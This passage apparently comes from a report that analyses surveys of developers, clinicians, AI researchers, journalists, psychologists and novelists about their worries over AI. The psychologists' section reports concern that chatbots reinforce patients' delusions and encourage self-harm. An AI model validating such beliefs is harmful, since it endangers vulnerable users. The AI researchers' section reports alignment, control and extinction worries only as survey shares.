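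The respondents had some grounds for pessimism. A quarter had been laid off at some point in their career, and nearly one in ten had been laid off in the previous nine months. About 60% of those who answered a question about their recent state of mind felt increasingly cynical about their work or industry. Miranda Heath, the researcher who wrote the overview, thinks AI is quietly adding to the uncertainty. She may be right, but layoffs and burnout also have older causes. In this survey, 62% of respondents had experienced burnout at some point in their career, the same proportion as in the 2025 survey. If AI had caused much new burnout in the past year, that share would probably have risen at least a little.

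JetBrains, which sells programming tools and AI features for them, ran the other big survey of 2025, with 24,534 respondents (*State of Developer Ecosystem Report 2025*, 2025). It asked specifically about concerns over AI in coding and software development. JetBrains' chapter on the results, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), reports that respondents mainly feared losing control, poor code quality, reliability and security, and losing their sense of professional competence. They wanted to hand dull tasks to AI and keep the creative and complex ones.

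A developer who spends the day approving code that she did not write and does not fully understand has lost control of her work and the part of it she was good at, even if her job and salary are unchanged. A survey limited to job loss would not record that. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 20% of respondents reported a related loss, saying they had become less confident in their own problem-solving since using AI tools. JetBrains' question was limited to software development, so it could not bring out worries about military use of AI or fake videos.

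### Four worries in the answers

The surveys mix at least four worries that the people who hold them would want different things done about.

| Worry | Closest published figure | What the figure leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own job | 15% saw a threat to their current job (Stack Overflow, 2025); 26% expected a forced career change (Devographics) | Whether AI or something else would cause the career change |
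| Prospects of junior developers | None | How many senior developers share the worry |
| Poor or insecure code from others | 87% were concerned about the accuracy of AI agents (Stack Overflow, 2025) | Whether they blame the tool or the colleague who trusted it |
| Use of AI by armies and employers | 45% chose military use (Bos and Tolinski) | What exactly they object to, and anything about employers |

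A commenter whom Greif quotes approvingly points out that you can lose your job to AI even if it can't do your work, because your boss only has to think it can. None of the figures in the first row separates the fear of this mistake from the fear that AI will do the job better. A developer who expects her manager to misjudge AI might welcome a rigorous public test of what it can't do.

Hale (2026), in *'AI is changing what it means to be a software developer'*, reports a study in which junior workers feared displacement, saying they were scared for their own long-term careers. But in Stack Overflow's 2025 figures, 56% of developers with one to five years' experience used AI daily, against 47% of those with more than ten, and 63% were favourable to it, against 60%. People still learning to code were less keen, at 53%. Juniors may both use AI most and fear it most because it is good at the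 kind of work employers used to give them. This explanation remains a guess, since the published summaries do not compare attitudes and fears for the same individuals. Our World in Data notes that Stack Overflow also publishes each respondent's answers, so researchers could test it.

Distrust of AI output is a worry about malfunction, in the sense used earlier, unless the developer also blames someone for relying on it. Most of the survey questions are only about the tool. In 2025, 81% of Stack Overflow's respondents had concerns about the security and privacy of data when using AI agents, which covers their own mistakes with customer records as well as their colleagues'. The answers about which tasks developers give to AI are more informative. In 2025, 76% of those who named tasks they would not give to AI included deploying and monitoring software, and in 2026 only 20% used AI to deploy,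 operate or troubleshoot systems that were already serving customers. Unchecked mistakes in these tasks reach other people fastest. It would still be better to ask developers directly how often they have had to repair AI-written code that a colleague submitted without reading it.

Military use of AI is hard to classify as either malicious or careless. One respondent might object to any use of AI in war, another to a commander who accepts a machine's list of targets without checking it, and a third only to the other side using it, yet all three would tick the same box. Worries about employers are even harder to count because they appear mostly in comments. *The Hype Meets the Data* mentions concern that managers will rely on AI too heavily to cut costs. Bos and Tolinski describe companies that order staff to use AI, as well as software that lets companies track how much each employee does.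 Hale reports that developers are using AI to keep managers happy. This also casts some doubt on usage figures as a sign of approval, since a developer who uses AI every day because her manager checks may not want to use it.

### What open calls to web developers cannot show

Open-call surveys differ in whom they miss. A survey about AI misses many developers who want nothing to do with it, who may avoid it because they fear for their jobs or because they think it is useless and therefore no danger to anyone. Stack Overflow found that 71% of daily AI users were favourable to AI in 2026, compared with 62% of all respondents, so having too many enthusiasts in a sample certainly raises the approval figures. It does not necessarily lower the fear figures, since heavy users also see most clearly how much of their work AI can do.

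Web developers are also only part of the profession. In Greif's survey, 77% used AI to write JavaScript, the main language of web pages, while 41% used it for Python and 11% for Rust, a language common in software that has to run fast and safely. Public examples of web code are plentiful, and a bug in a web page is often easy to fix. A programmer who writes control software for pacemakers may see AI as less of a threat to her job and have much more reason to worry about others using it carelessly.

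Surveys of developers seldom reach people who have lost their jobs and left the field, which is their most serious gap on the question of job loss. The quarter of Devographics respondents who reported a layoff were mostly people who had returned to the field or were still looking for work. If AI pushed the most frightened tenth of developers out of the profession in a year, the next open survey could show less fear even if everyone who remained was as afraid as before. For example, if 30 of every 100 developers were afraid and 10 of those 30 left, the share afraid would fall from 30% to 22% (20 of 90).

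Each open call also recruits a new set of volunteers, so a change in the results from one survey to the next could mean that developers changed their minds or that different developers answered. To tell which, researchers would have to pick developers at random, for instance from payroll or tax records, and ask the same people the same questions every year, including those who no longer write code for a living.

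## Surveys of radiologists and other clinicians

Many radiologists belong to professional societies that keep membership lists. Researchers who send a survey through a society therefore know how many people they invited, unlike the organisers of an open call to programmers, but most of the people invited don't reply.

### The 2019 survey and its 38%

Later studies in Britain, Turkey and China compare their results with a survey that Huisman and colleagues ran from April to July 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT came out. The survey had 1,041 respondents from 54 countries, but 83% worked in Europe. The 3.9% response rate covers only the members of three national societies, and it ranged from 2.2% of the French members and 2.6% of the Italian to 13.7% of the Dutch. Another 310 people responded through social media or the researchers' own contacts, and nobody knows how many others saw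 the link.

The 38% comes from a question about the profession, not the respondent's own job. Huisman and colleagues asked, "Do you think the diagnostic radiologist's job is in danger due to AI?" and 13% said yes, 25% said maybe and 62% said no. They counted both yes and maybe as fear of replacement, although the question does not mention fear. When they asked the 401 people who said yes or maybe for their reasons, 329 expected the radiologist's role to change without AI replacing radiologists, 42 expected full replacement, and 23 expected partial replacement with less demand for radiologists. So 6% of all respondents gave some form of replacement as their reason.

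*Impact of artificial intelligence on radiology* (Codari, Melazzini and colleagues, 2019) reports a late 2018 survey of the European Society of Radiology, to which 675 of the 24,000 members contacted responded. Of all respondents, 23% expected AI to reduce job opportunities and 32% expected it to increase them. Huisman and colleagues compared their own result with this survey and wrote that 42% foresaw fewer job opportunities, but that figure is a share of the 375 respondents who expected AI to affect job opportunities at all.

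### Knowledge of AI and fear of it

Huisman and colleagues also looked for characteristics that went with fear, using logistic regression. The method works with odds instead of percentages. If a share $p$ of a group is afraid, the odds of fear in that group are $p/(1-p)$, and the regression fits the equation

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots$$

Each $x$ records one characteristic, such as age, gender or level of knowledge. The *adjusted odds ratio* for a characteristic is $e^{b}$, where $b$ is its coefficient in the equation. If two groups differ in that characteristic but are alike in all the others, multiplying the odds in one group by this ratio gives the odds in the other.

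Radiologists who rated their knowledge of AI as intermediate had an adjusted odds ratio of 0.40 for fear (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.80). If 40% of the comparison group were afraid, the odds in that group would be 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. The odds among radiologists with intermediate knowledge would then be 0.67 × 0.40 = 0.27, so about 21% of them would be afraid. That is about half the comparison group's share, not 40% of it. With the same comparison group, the confidence interval corresponds to shares from 12% to 35%.

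The odds ratio for fear was 0.43 among respondents with advanced knowledge, close to the ratio for intermediate knowledge, but those with basic knowledge had higher odds of fear (1.56). Men had higher odds than women (1.86). Older respondents had lower odds, with a ratio of 0.77 for each additional ten years of age, or 0.46 over thirty years, which fits the point that younger people have more of their career left to lose. Respondents who answered yes or maybe about fear also had 4.4 times the odds of doubting that they would choose radiology again.

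Huisman and colleagues suggest that people who have encountered AI only briefly may fear it more because they do not know its limits, although they acknowledge that they cannot deduce the reasons from their data. They recommend adding AI to radiologists' training.

The paper does not identify the comparison group for each level of knowledge. The natural choice would be the 47 people who had never heard of AI, but with so small a group, the upper end of each confidence interval would be at least about three times the lower end. The upper end is about four times the lower for intermediate and advanced knowledge, but only twice the lower for basic knowledge (1.10 to 2.21), so the comparison group there must have been larger. The ratios for different levels of knowledge are therefore probably not on the same scale, which makes it less certain that a little knowledge frightens people while more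 reassures them.

Even if the ratios were comparable, they would not show that learning about AI removes fear. Radiologists who like new technology may read about AI and worry less about it, while those who feel threatened may avoid the subject. Respondents also rated their own knowledge, so a confident person could score high on knowledge and low on fear without having learned anything.

Self-selection can produce the same pattern. Huisman and colleagues accept that their low response rate distorts the percentages. It may also distort the links between knowledge and attitude, though they argue that these should hold. Suppose that, of 20,000 radiologists, half know AI well and half fear it, with no relation between knowledge and fear. Suppose also that radiologists who either know AI well or fear it are more likely to answer a survey about it.

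| Group | Radiologists | Share who answer | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know AI well, afraid | 5,000 | 6% | 300 |
| Know AI well, not afraid | 5,000 | 6% | 300 |
| Know little, afraid | 5,000 | 6% | 300 |
| Know little, not afraid | 5,000 | 2% | 100 |

Of the 600 respondents who know AI well, 300 are afraid, so the odds of being afraid are 1. Of the 400 others, 300 are afraid, so the odds are 3. The researchers would report an odds ratio of 0.33 for knowledge, which would come entirely from who answered. The example's overall response rate is 5%, slightly higher than the real one.

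Later evidence has not settled whether radiologists who know more about AI see it differently. Adelsmayr, Janisch and colleagues (2024), in *Facing the AI challenge in radiology*, found no statistically significant link between knowledge and views among 66 radiologists in the Austrian state of Styria. Only about nine rated their knowledge as good or very good, too few to show a link or rule one out. A better test would be to offer an AI course to a random half of a group of volunteers and ask everyone about their fears before the course and a year later.

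### Surveys since 2024

Newer surveys are smaller and mostly national. *Assessing Artificial Intelligence in Breast Imaging* (Nenow, Abdelrahman and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2024 survey sent to 2,264 members of the Society of Breast Imaging in the United States, of whom 162 responded. Of these radiologists, 55.6% already used AI that marks suspicious areas on the images they read, so many of them were judging a tool they knew. *Perceptions and attitudes towards AI among trainee and qualified radiologists* (Nciki and Hlabangana, 2025) is based on 100 paper questionnaires collected at six training hospitals in South Africa. None of the respondents used AI in their daily work, and most (77%) knew about it from the media.

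Two large surveys asked about the threat to jobs, but neither article gives the share of respondents who were afraid. In *Artificial Intelligence Adoption and Perspectives Among Turkish Radiologists*, Eren Güzel and Bozer (2025) set out to measure concern about displacement and expected most radiologists not to see an imminent threat, but they did not report the result. In China, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Attitudes of radiologists and interns toward the adoption of GPT-like technologies*, included a statement about the threat to radiologists' jobs, but reported only that the answers had no clear link with support for the technology. Of the respondents, 94.9% supported it, although only 9.7% had ever used it. Heads of department had forwarded the questionnaire, which may have discouraged criticism even though the answers were anonymous.

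*Conditional Acceptance and the Optimism–Knowledge Gap* (Wiedermann, Piccoliori and colleagues, 2026) reviews 35 studies of attitudes to AI in Italian health care. In one of them, Coppola's 2021 national survey of radiologists, 88.9% were not afraid of losing their jobs to AI. *Physician perceptions of artificial intelligence in Northern Italy healthcare* (Torricelli, Torricelli and colleagues, 2025) is a more recent survey of hospital doctors in several specialties. Of the 362 doctors emailed, 176 responded, 113 of them radiologists or radiology residents.

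| Survey | When | Who answered | What the researchers asked | Share afraid, or nearest figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International, Huisman and colleagues | April–July 2019 | 1,041 radiologists and residents | Whether the diagnostic radiologist's job is in danger due to AI | 13% yes, 25% maybe |
| Italy, Coppola, reported by Wiedermann and colleagues | Published 2021 | Members of the national radiology society | Fear of losing one's job to AI | 11.1% did not say they were unafraid |
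| China, Xia and colleagues | October 2023–May 2024 | 1,289 radiologists and interns | Threat of GPT-like tools to radiologists' jobs | Not given |
| United States, Nenow and colleagues | May 2024 | 162 breast radiologists | Whether AI might threaten job security | 27.5% |
| Austria, Adelsmayr and colleagues | 2024 | 66 radiologists | Replacement in the next 10–15 years | 46.0% expected partial replacement |
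| South Africa, Nciki and Hlabangana | Published January 2025 | 100 radiologists and trainees | Whether they agree that AI will not replace human radiologists | 6% disagreed |
| Turkey, Eren Güzel and Bozer | January–March 2025 | 244 radiologists | Concern about job displacement | Not given |
| Northern Italy, Torricelli and colleagues | Published November 2025 | 176 hospital doctors | Up to three main effects of AI on medical employment | 71% chose fewer chances of employment |

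No two rows have the same question, so the table cannot show whether fear has risen or fallen since 2019.

The 2019 survey's 38% afraid and the Italian survey's 88.9% unafraid are compatible, because the 2019 figure depends on which answers count as fear. If everyone who said yes or maybe counts as afraid, 62% were unafraid. If only those who expected full or partial replacement count, about 94% were unafraid. The Italian 88.9% lies between these two figures, as one would expect from a question about fear of losing a job. A radiologist who thinks AI will change her work a great deal could answer "maybe" to the first question and "not afraid" to the second.

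Differences between countries do not explain the gap between the two surveys well. Both recruited members of the same Italian society, who made up 26% of the 2019 sample, and Huisman and colleagues found no link between fear and the society through which respondents joined the survey. The surveys reached different people at different times, which may explain part of the gap.

The same problem affects the other rows. In Austria, 50.8% did not expect full replacement and 46.0% expected partial replacement, which fits 32 and 29 of 63 answers. These figures probably come from a single question, with the remaining two people expecting full replacement. If so, about 3% of the Austrian radiologists expect AI to replace them, or nearly half if partial replacement counts. In northern Italy, 71% of the doctors chose fewer job opportunities as a main effect of AI, yet 65% thought that no specialty was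 at risk of disappearing. Of the 35% who disagreed, most named radiology.

Radiologists seem to bring up job loss less often when nobody prompts them. In the interviews for *From resistance to reliance*, only 4 of 18 mentioned it.

### Standing, pay and workload

In Coppola's survey, 60.3% of Italian radiologists saw a risk that their reputation would suffer compared with other doctors, more than five times the share who might have feared for their jobs. With AI's help, a cardiologist who now sends heart scans to a radiologist could read them herself, and the work would move to another specialty. In northern Italy, 55% of the doctors surveyed chose replacement by other professionals as a main effect of AI on employment.

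This is mainly worry about the profession. It becomes fear of displacement when a radiologist expects to lose enough scans to endanger her own job. It also includes a second-order worry if she thinks the cardiologist will miss whatever the software misses.

In mid-2019, 632 ophthalmologists, dermatologists and imaging specialists in Australia and New Zealand completed an online survey about AI. Among the imaging specialists, 87.8% expected AI to affect their own workforce more than other health professionals in their field, such as radiographers. But the ophthalmologists expected optometrists to be affected more than themselves.

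Worry about lower pay is closer to fear of displacement, because AI could reduce what a job pays without eliminating it. In the American survey, 34.9% believed that AI could reduce reimbursement, while 27.5% saw a possible threat to job security. In Austria, 87.7% of radiologists did not expect AI to lower their income. This difference may exist because American doctors are often paid per scan, and insurers could cut that fee if they think AI has made reading quicker.

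Radiologists disagree more about workload. In 2018, of the 504 European radiologists who expected AI to change the workload of reporting scans, 256 expected it to fall and 248 expected it to rise. In Turkey in 2025, 76.6% thought AI would reduce their workload. Both groups of Europeans may have been right, since software that saves time on each scan also lets a hospital ask for more scans per day. A radiologist who worries that managers will set quotas based on marketing claims has a second-order worry about careless use. The 71.5% of American breast radiologists who called higher equipment prices a barrier to adoption were complaining about the product, which is not one of the three kinds of worry.

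### Errors and who answers for them

When Nenow and colleagues asked the American breast radiologists where the software produced the most false alarms, 75.9% named scars from earlier surgery and 69.3% named benign calcifications, which are harmless specks of calcium. Most respondents (61.7%) also thought the software was best at detecting calcifications. It seems to be better at finding them than at judging whether they matter. A false alarm can lead to a second appointment and sometimes a biopsy, so the 63.3% who listed lack of trust among the barriers had good reason.

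Of the 93 Turkish radiologists who had used AI tools, 41 reported at least one case in which the software and the radiologist disagreed, and 37 of those 41 judged that the radiologist had been right. This is weak evidence about the software's accuracy, because the radiologists were judging their own side of the dispute and some missed cancers are discovered only years later.

Doctors fear both AI errors and being held responsible for them. The northern Italian doctors chose legal consequences more often than any other harm (65%), ahead of a worse relationship with patients (60%) and deep changes to the medical role (52%). Most Turkish radiologists (61.1%) said that software developers should be legally responsible for AI errors. Patients may disagree. Wiedermann and colleagues describe a survey of Italian cancer patients by Cavallucci in which 73.5% still held the doctor responsible when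 AI had supported the decision. In an Italian survey of women having mammograms, by Pesapane, 52% thought that the developer and the radiologist should share the blame.

Suppose the software marks a spot on a lung scan, the radiologist decides it is harmless, and the patient turns out to have cancer. The record now shows that she overruled software that was right. If she accepts every mark to protect herself, she sends healthy people for biopsies. She can face this problem even if her job is safe and nobody has misused anything. The worry becomes second-order if the hospital bought the tool to speed up the work and left her to sign off on the results.

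### Technology companies in charge of health care

Doctors surveyed in Australia and New Zealand ranked a fixed list of concerns. Overall, they were most concerned about health care passing to large technology and data companies, followed by liability for machine errors and then less reliance on specialists for diagnosis and advice. Eye doctors and imaging specialists also put the move to large companies first, while skin doctors put liability first. The respondents were volunteers, and the response rate among the imaging specialists was only 5.1%.

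The concern about companies is a clear case of second-order worry, because it would remain even if the software never made a mistake. A company that owns both the software and the patient data could decide which diseases are worth detecting, raise its prices once hospitals depend on it, or sell the data. None of this needs to be malicious or careless in the sense used earlier, and much of it could be legal, but a doctor may still think it bad for patients. It can also worry the profession, since specialists would lose their say over how they practise.

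Huisman and colleagues also raise the possibility that data will be used for financial reasons instead of patient care, and they argue that radiologists should adopt AI partly to prevent this. In their survey, 79% of respondents agreed that radiologists should take the lead in developing AI. Several of the study's researchers declared ties to companies in medical imaging and data. In Coppola's survey, 90.4% of Italian radiologists thought that rules on AI were necessary. In China, respondents who rated the introduction of government regulation more positively were also more likely to support GPT-like tools.

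### Radiographers

Radiographers position patients and operate the scanners, and radiologists usually interpret the images. In *R-AI-diographers*, Walsh, Stogiannos and colleagues (2025) surveyed 322 radiographers, including students, in the United Kingdom in the summer of 2023. The researchers relied on radiographers to pass the survey on to one another, and 56.8% of respondents had never knowingly used AI.

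Most respondents (81.2%) agreed that "AI will only ever assist radiographers, never replace them". Yet 31.7% expected job and career opportunities to decrease, while 26.9% expected an increase and 35.9% expected no change. The two results are consistent, since hospitals can cut posts without replacing the whole profession.

Skill was the most common theme in respondents' written comments about their concerns (106 comments). One respondent worried about careless use, fearing that people reading scans would rely on AI and miss obvious abnormalities, "assuming the AI is correct". The efficiency of AI itself was the theme of 28 comments. One of these combined fear of job loss with worry about careless use, as the respondent expected people to overstate AI's savings and then cut the radiography workforce.

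Radiographers also worried about their standing. In 26 comments on how their role would change, they described a loss of status, and one predicted that they would become "technicians or healthcare assistants". They fear that their job will need less expertise, while radiologists fear that other doctors will take over theirs. Radiographers expected more autonomy in 61 comments, and less freedom or more dependence on the technology in 42.

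The British answers come from a Europe-wide survey. In a second *R-AI-diographers* paper, Stogiannos, Walsh and colleagues (2025) report on 2,206 radiographers in 37 countries, who were optimistic overall but had concerns about deskilling, professional identity and job prospects. Those with some education in AI were more optimistic, with an average score of 2.15 against 1.89 for those without. Hands-on experience was much less closely related to optimism. The correlation was 0.047, which accounts for about 0.2% of the variation and was statistically significant only because the sample was so large. As with Huisman's odds ratios, the link with education may not be causal, since optimists may be more likely to sign up for courses.

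*Perceptions of artificial intelligence for radiographic image accuracy* (Kaifi, Yamani and colleagues, 2026), a survey in Saudi Arabia, found that 82.7% of respondents disagreed that AI would eventually replace radiologic technologists, as radiographers are called there. This resembles the British result, but 68 of the 81 respondents were students and only nine were working technologists. Students who expected AI to take the job would have had a reason to choose another course, so the survey may underrepresent that view.

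### Physicians in general

The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* had 1,692 respondents across specialties, who answered between 15 January and 2 February 2026. Of these, 37% were more excited than concerned about AI and 40% felt both equally, which leaves at most 23% who were more concerned.

The published results include no question about respondents losing their jobs. In the closest question, about burnout, 70% chose "offloading or replacing some clinical tasks" as a way AI could affect doctors' wellbeing, which the association counts as a benefit. A survey of radiologists would probably list the same prospect as a threat. Many general physicians may have too much paperwork to see losing a few tasks as a danger, but the results cannot confirm this.

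In the survey, 28% of doctors were very or somewhat concerned about losing their own skills, 40% about their colleagues losing theirs, and 70% about loss of skills among current medical students and residents. Some of this difference may be vanity, since people often think they are better than others at resisting temptation. But a doctor with thirty years of practice also has skills to fall back on, whereas a resident who relies on AI from the first day may never acquire them. Consistent with this, 35% of doctors with less than ten years in practice were concerned about their own skills, compared with 21% of those with more than thirty.

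Of these three answers, concern about residents is worry for the profession. Concern about colleagues is closer to second-order worry about careless use, because patients would suffer if a colleague could no longer spot the software's mistakes. Concern about one's own skills doesn't fit any of the kinds of worry well, and the same is true of that concern among the programmers in DORA's interviews.

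Doctors' feelings about their own careers were more mixed in northern Italy. When Torricelli and colleagues asked how AI made respondents feel about their future careers, 34% chose optimism and 13% enthusiasm, while 30% chose worry and 9% anxiety. Women were more negative than men, whereas men had higher odds of fear in the 2019 survey of radiologists. Both results could be right, since the Italian question was about feelings and the 2019 question was about danger to a job. Neither result shows whether the worried doctors were thinking of lawsuits, patients or their pay.

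The American doctors agreed with the Italians on liability. Asked to rank seven kinds of regulation by how much they would increase trust in AI and the likelihood of using it, they ranked clear rules on liability highest on average, and 31% put them first. 55% wanted to be consulted on what their workplaces buy, and 30% wanted responsibility for bringing AI in. When asked how they would like to receive training, they chose instruction from AI companies least often, at 14%.

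In the American Medical Association's survey, privacy was the only one of ten areas in which more doctors expected AI to do harm than good. When their own institution provided the AI tools, 42% of doctors were somewhat or very concerned about patient privacy, compared with 71% when the tools came from elsewhere. The main difference between the two questions is who handles the patients' data, so they measure worry about misuse more directly than most surveys of clinicians do.

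## Surveys of AI researchers, journalists, psychologists and writers

AI researchers understand the technology better than most doctors or web developers, and many of them write code, which is among the kinds of work most exposed to AI. They are well placed to notice both threats to their own jobs and harmful uses of AI. The largest survey of them is the University College London one that Karanam worked on. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) gives its full results.

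### What AI researchers worry about most

O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed AI researchers from 20 June to 22 July 2024. They emailed 99,516 people chosen at random from the 165,226 who had written 43,325 AI papers posted to an online archive between January 2020 and February 2024. The final analysis included 4,260 people, or 4.3% of those emailed. The published response rate is higher, at 7.6%, because it counts everyone who started the questionnaire. Of the people in the final analysis, 77% worked at universities or research organisations and 81% were men.

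When asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", 3,718 people wrote an answer. The team first tried software that groups texts by topic, but the results weren't useful. One researcher then sorted a tenth of the answers into 65 categories. The team refined these into 51 and coded every answer by hand, assigning each to up to three categories.

| Category | Share of answers | What it covers |
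|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% | Intentional harm |
| Misuse | 9.9% | Incorrect or inappropriate use |
| Misinformation | 8.8% | False or misleading content |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% | AI replacing workers or reducing employment |
| Bias | 4.5% | Unfair outcomes |
| Privacy | 4.0% | Exposure or exploitation of private information |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% | Whether AI follows human values and stays under human control |
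| Existential risk | 3.4% | Catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI |
| Overuse | 3.3% | Unnecessary use of AI, or too much reliance on it |
| Uncritical use | 3.0% | Blind trust in AI |

Nearly 25% of the answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. Misinformation, manipulation (1.9%) and fraud (0.9%) are separate categories, but they are also mostly about what people do with AI. Including them would bring the share to between 25% and 37%, depending on how many answers fall into more than one category. Even the lower figure is more than three times the share that mentioned jobs.

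The 7.1% for jobs is weak evidence of whether researchers feared for their own jobs, because the question was about AI in general and the sample answer for this category is a prediction of "massive unemployment" among office workers. Researchers in firms mentioned jobs slightly more often than those in universities (9% against 7%), but at most about 850 of the answers came from firms, and a gap of that size is close to what chance alone could produce.

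The share of researchers most worried about loss of control depends on how the team drew its categories. O'Donovan and colleagues emphasise that only 3% were most worried about existential risk, but they count alignment and control separately. Together the two categories account for between 4.0% and 7.4% of the answers, so roughly as many researchers may have been most worried about loss of control as about jobs. Karanam also points out that the 3% figure is incomplete for this reason.

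The makeup of the sample also affects the ranking. Bias worried 8% of the women and 4% of the men. If half the respondents had been women, the overall share would have been about 6%, enough to put bias in fifth place, just behind jobs.

### How the question decides which worries appear

In 2023, another group asked 2,778 AI researchers to forecast how AI would develop and to estimate the probability that it would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. O'Donovan and colleagues object that this treats researchers as experts with special knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain and divided they are. The extinction question also doesn't capture other worries. A researcher who thinks the main danger of AI is fraud can answer "1%", but the survey then records only her view of extinction.

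Their own survey shows how much the question format matters. When researchers picked AI's negative effects from a list, the three most common choices were disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The last two had hardly come up in the open answers, where 1.1% mentioned training data, 4.0% privacy, 1.2% security and 0.9% fraud. When asked directly about training data in a separate question, more than 65% wanted some limit on what AI companies may use. Most of these researchers cared about consent, but few would have named it as their greatest worry.

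The open answers also don't show how likely researchers think each harm is. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% and sees fake videos every week might well write "fake videos". The 3.4% is therefore compatible with a survey in which many researchers give extinction a substantial probability. It also does not establish O'Donovan and colleagues' conclusion that researchers tend to view AI as "normal technology" and not as a potential superintelligence. In their survey, 51% agreed that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people at most intellectual work) is inevitable, and 24% disagreed.

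Those who thought it inevitable were more likely to worry most about existential risk or alignment (5% against 1%) and much less likely to worry about hype (2% against 10%). The answers date from mid-2024, and researchers who have since changed their minds about AI's future abilities have probably changed their worries too. But if everyone had answered like those who thought it inevitable, only about 5% would have put these risks first, well below the share for malicious use.

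Despite worries about AI, 87% of the researchers surveyed thought its benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the British public in a government survey. O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a survey by Bao and others, in which 40.9% of 2,352 AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits.

### Journalists and the threat to journalism

*AI Adoption by UK Journalists and their Newsrooms* (Thurman, Thäsler-Kordonouri and Fletcher, 2025) draws on a survey of 1,004 journalists that ran from late August to early November 2024. Two of the three researchers emailed 18,263 people chosen at random from a list of 40,040, mostly taken from a commercial database. At least 5.5% replied, and the true rate is probably higher because many of the emails never arrived.

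Of the journalists surveyed, 62% saw AI as a large or very large threat to journalism, while 15% saw it as a large or very large opportunity. Those who saw a threat could have meant that newspapers will cut staff, that readers will stop believing the news, or that AI summaries will take readers away, so the 62% does not measure fear of job loss. The questionnaire covered job security in its questions on working conditions, not in those on AI.

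Respondents also rated seven possible ethical consequences of using AI in journalism. Sixty percent were extremely concerned about lower public trust, 57% about harm to accuracy, 54% about loss of originality, 35% about inadvertent plagiarism and 25% about inadvertent exposure of personal data. These items are mostly about careless use and the profession's standing, and none is about deliberately faking news. Privacy came last, although it was the area where American doctors were most likely to expect harm. This is a little surprising because journalists have sources to protect.

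AI can also harm journalists who neither chose nor used it. In early 2025, Apple suspended its AI-written news alerts after sending out inaccurate ones with the BBC's logo. This is a worry for the profession as well as for BBC reporters, because readers may trust the BBC less when another company's product puts false claims under its name.

Senior journalists felt less threatened by AI than junior ones, but they worried about its ethical consequences about as much. Among journalists with limited editorial responsibility, 67% saw AI as a large threat and 10% saw it as a large opportunity. Among those who make long-term decisions for their organisation, 53% saw a large threat and 34% a large opportunity. The average difference in ethical concern between levels of seniority was 5 percentage points or less.

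Knowledge of AI also affected the two attitudes differently. Thurman and colleagues tested journalists' knowledge with six true-or-false statements, which is better evidence than the self-ratings in the radiologists' survey. Journalists who got at least five right were more likely than those who got fewer than three to see a large opportunity (24% against 7%), but nearly as likely to see a large threat (57% against 60%), and they tended to have greater ethical concerns. So knowing how AI works did not reassure journalists much, and it may have given them more specific worries.

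The survey was also limited to people who earned at least half their income from journalism or worked at it for at least 18 hours a week. That is a sensible definition of a journalist, but it could exclude a freelancer who no longer got enough commissions. Like developers who have left programming, such freelancers have the most reason to fear for their work but are the hardest for surveys to reach.

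### Psychologists and their patients' chatbots

Psychologists are in an unusual position because their patients can use the same AI tools without them. In the newest large survey, from April 2026, the American Psychological Association (APA) emailed a random sample of more than 22,000 licensed US psychologists, and 1,242 responded. The APA's *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals* reports that 97% of respondents thought chatbots may inadvertently reinforce negative behaviours or delusional beliefs, and 89% thought they may inadvertently encourage self-harm.

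These figures are very high partly because of the word "may". A psychologist can agree that a chatbot may encourage self-harm because of one serious case, without thinking it common. Psychologists' reports from their own practice were less alarming. Among those whose patients had ongoing conversations with chatbots, 36% reported that patients were becoming dependent on one and 15% that patients were developing distorted thinking or delusions. But 68% had patients who felt supported or validated by a chatbot, and 41% had patients who used one to reinforce healthy coping skills.

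It is unclear whether this is worry about misuse. A chatbot that agrees with a patient's delusion has malfunctioned, in the sense used earlier, even if the patient did nothing wrong. The worry becomes second-order if the psychologist blames the company for offering such a product to vulnerable people. "Careless use" is a harsher description, but it fits a patient who relies on a general-purpose chatbot for a diagnosis and never checks it with anyone. In the survey, 39% of psychologists had talked with patients who had used AI to diagnose themselves.

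The closest result on psychologists' own work is that 24% thought patients would one day prefer therapy chatbots to human professionals. This is a poor guide to how many feared for their income. Psychologists could lose patients even if patients' preferences stayed the same, because chatbots are free or cheap and have no waiting list. They could also lose some patients and still be fully booked.

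Psychologists also have a professional stake in the answer. Someone who fears losing patients to chatbots has a reason to emphasise the dangers, but so does someone who has watched a patient get worse, and both would give the same survey answers. That 40% were optimistic that chatbots could help when no professional is available is some evidence that self-interest does not explain all the responses.

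In January and February 2026, Vernmark and Andersson surveyed 1,077 psychologists and students for *Generative AI Adoption Among Swedish Psychologists and Psychology Master's Students* (2026). Ethics was a leading concern here too. When respondents rated the future impact of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content), ethical challenges had the most negative average score. Nearly half (44.6%) said they had patients or clients who used it for their mental health, but only 30.5% used it at work daily or weekly.

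### Writers, translators, illustrators and photographers

Surveys of creative workers gave very different results, because many respondents had already lost income. The University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work* describes a survey of 258 published novelists between February and May 2025. Of these, 51% thought AI was likely to replace their work as fiction writers entirely, 39% said their income had already suffered, and 85% expected it to fall in future. Some of the losses were outside fiction, since most novelists can't live on their books alone and the freelance copywriting and translation that many depend on were disappearing.

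The British novelists had also experienced several forms of misuse. Fifty-nine percent said they knew that companies had trained AI on their work without permission or payment. Some had found books for sale under their names that they had not written. Others had found reviews, apparently written by AI, that gave their books bad ratings and mixed up the characters. Writers and performers elsewhere have gone on strike over AI, but the novelists mostly wanted changes in the law. Of the 332 people in the full survey, which included agents and publishing staff, 86% wanted AI companies to ask permission before using any work.

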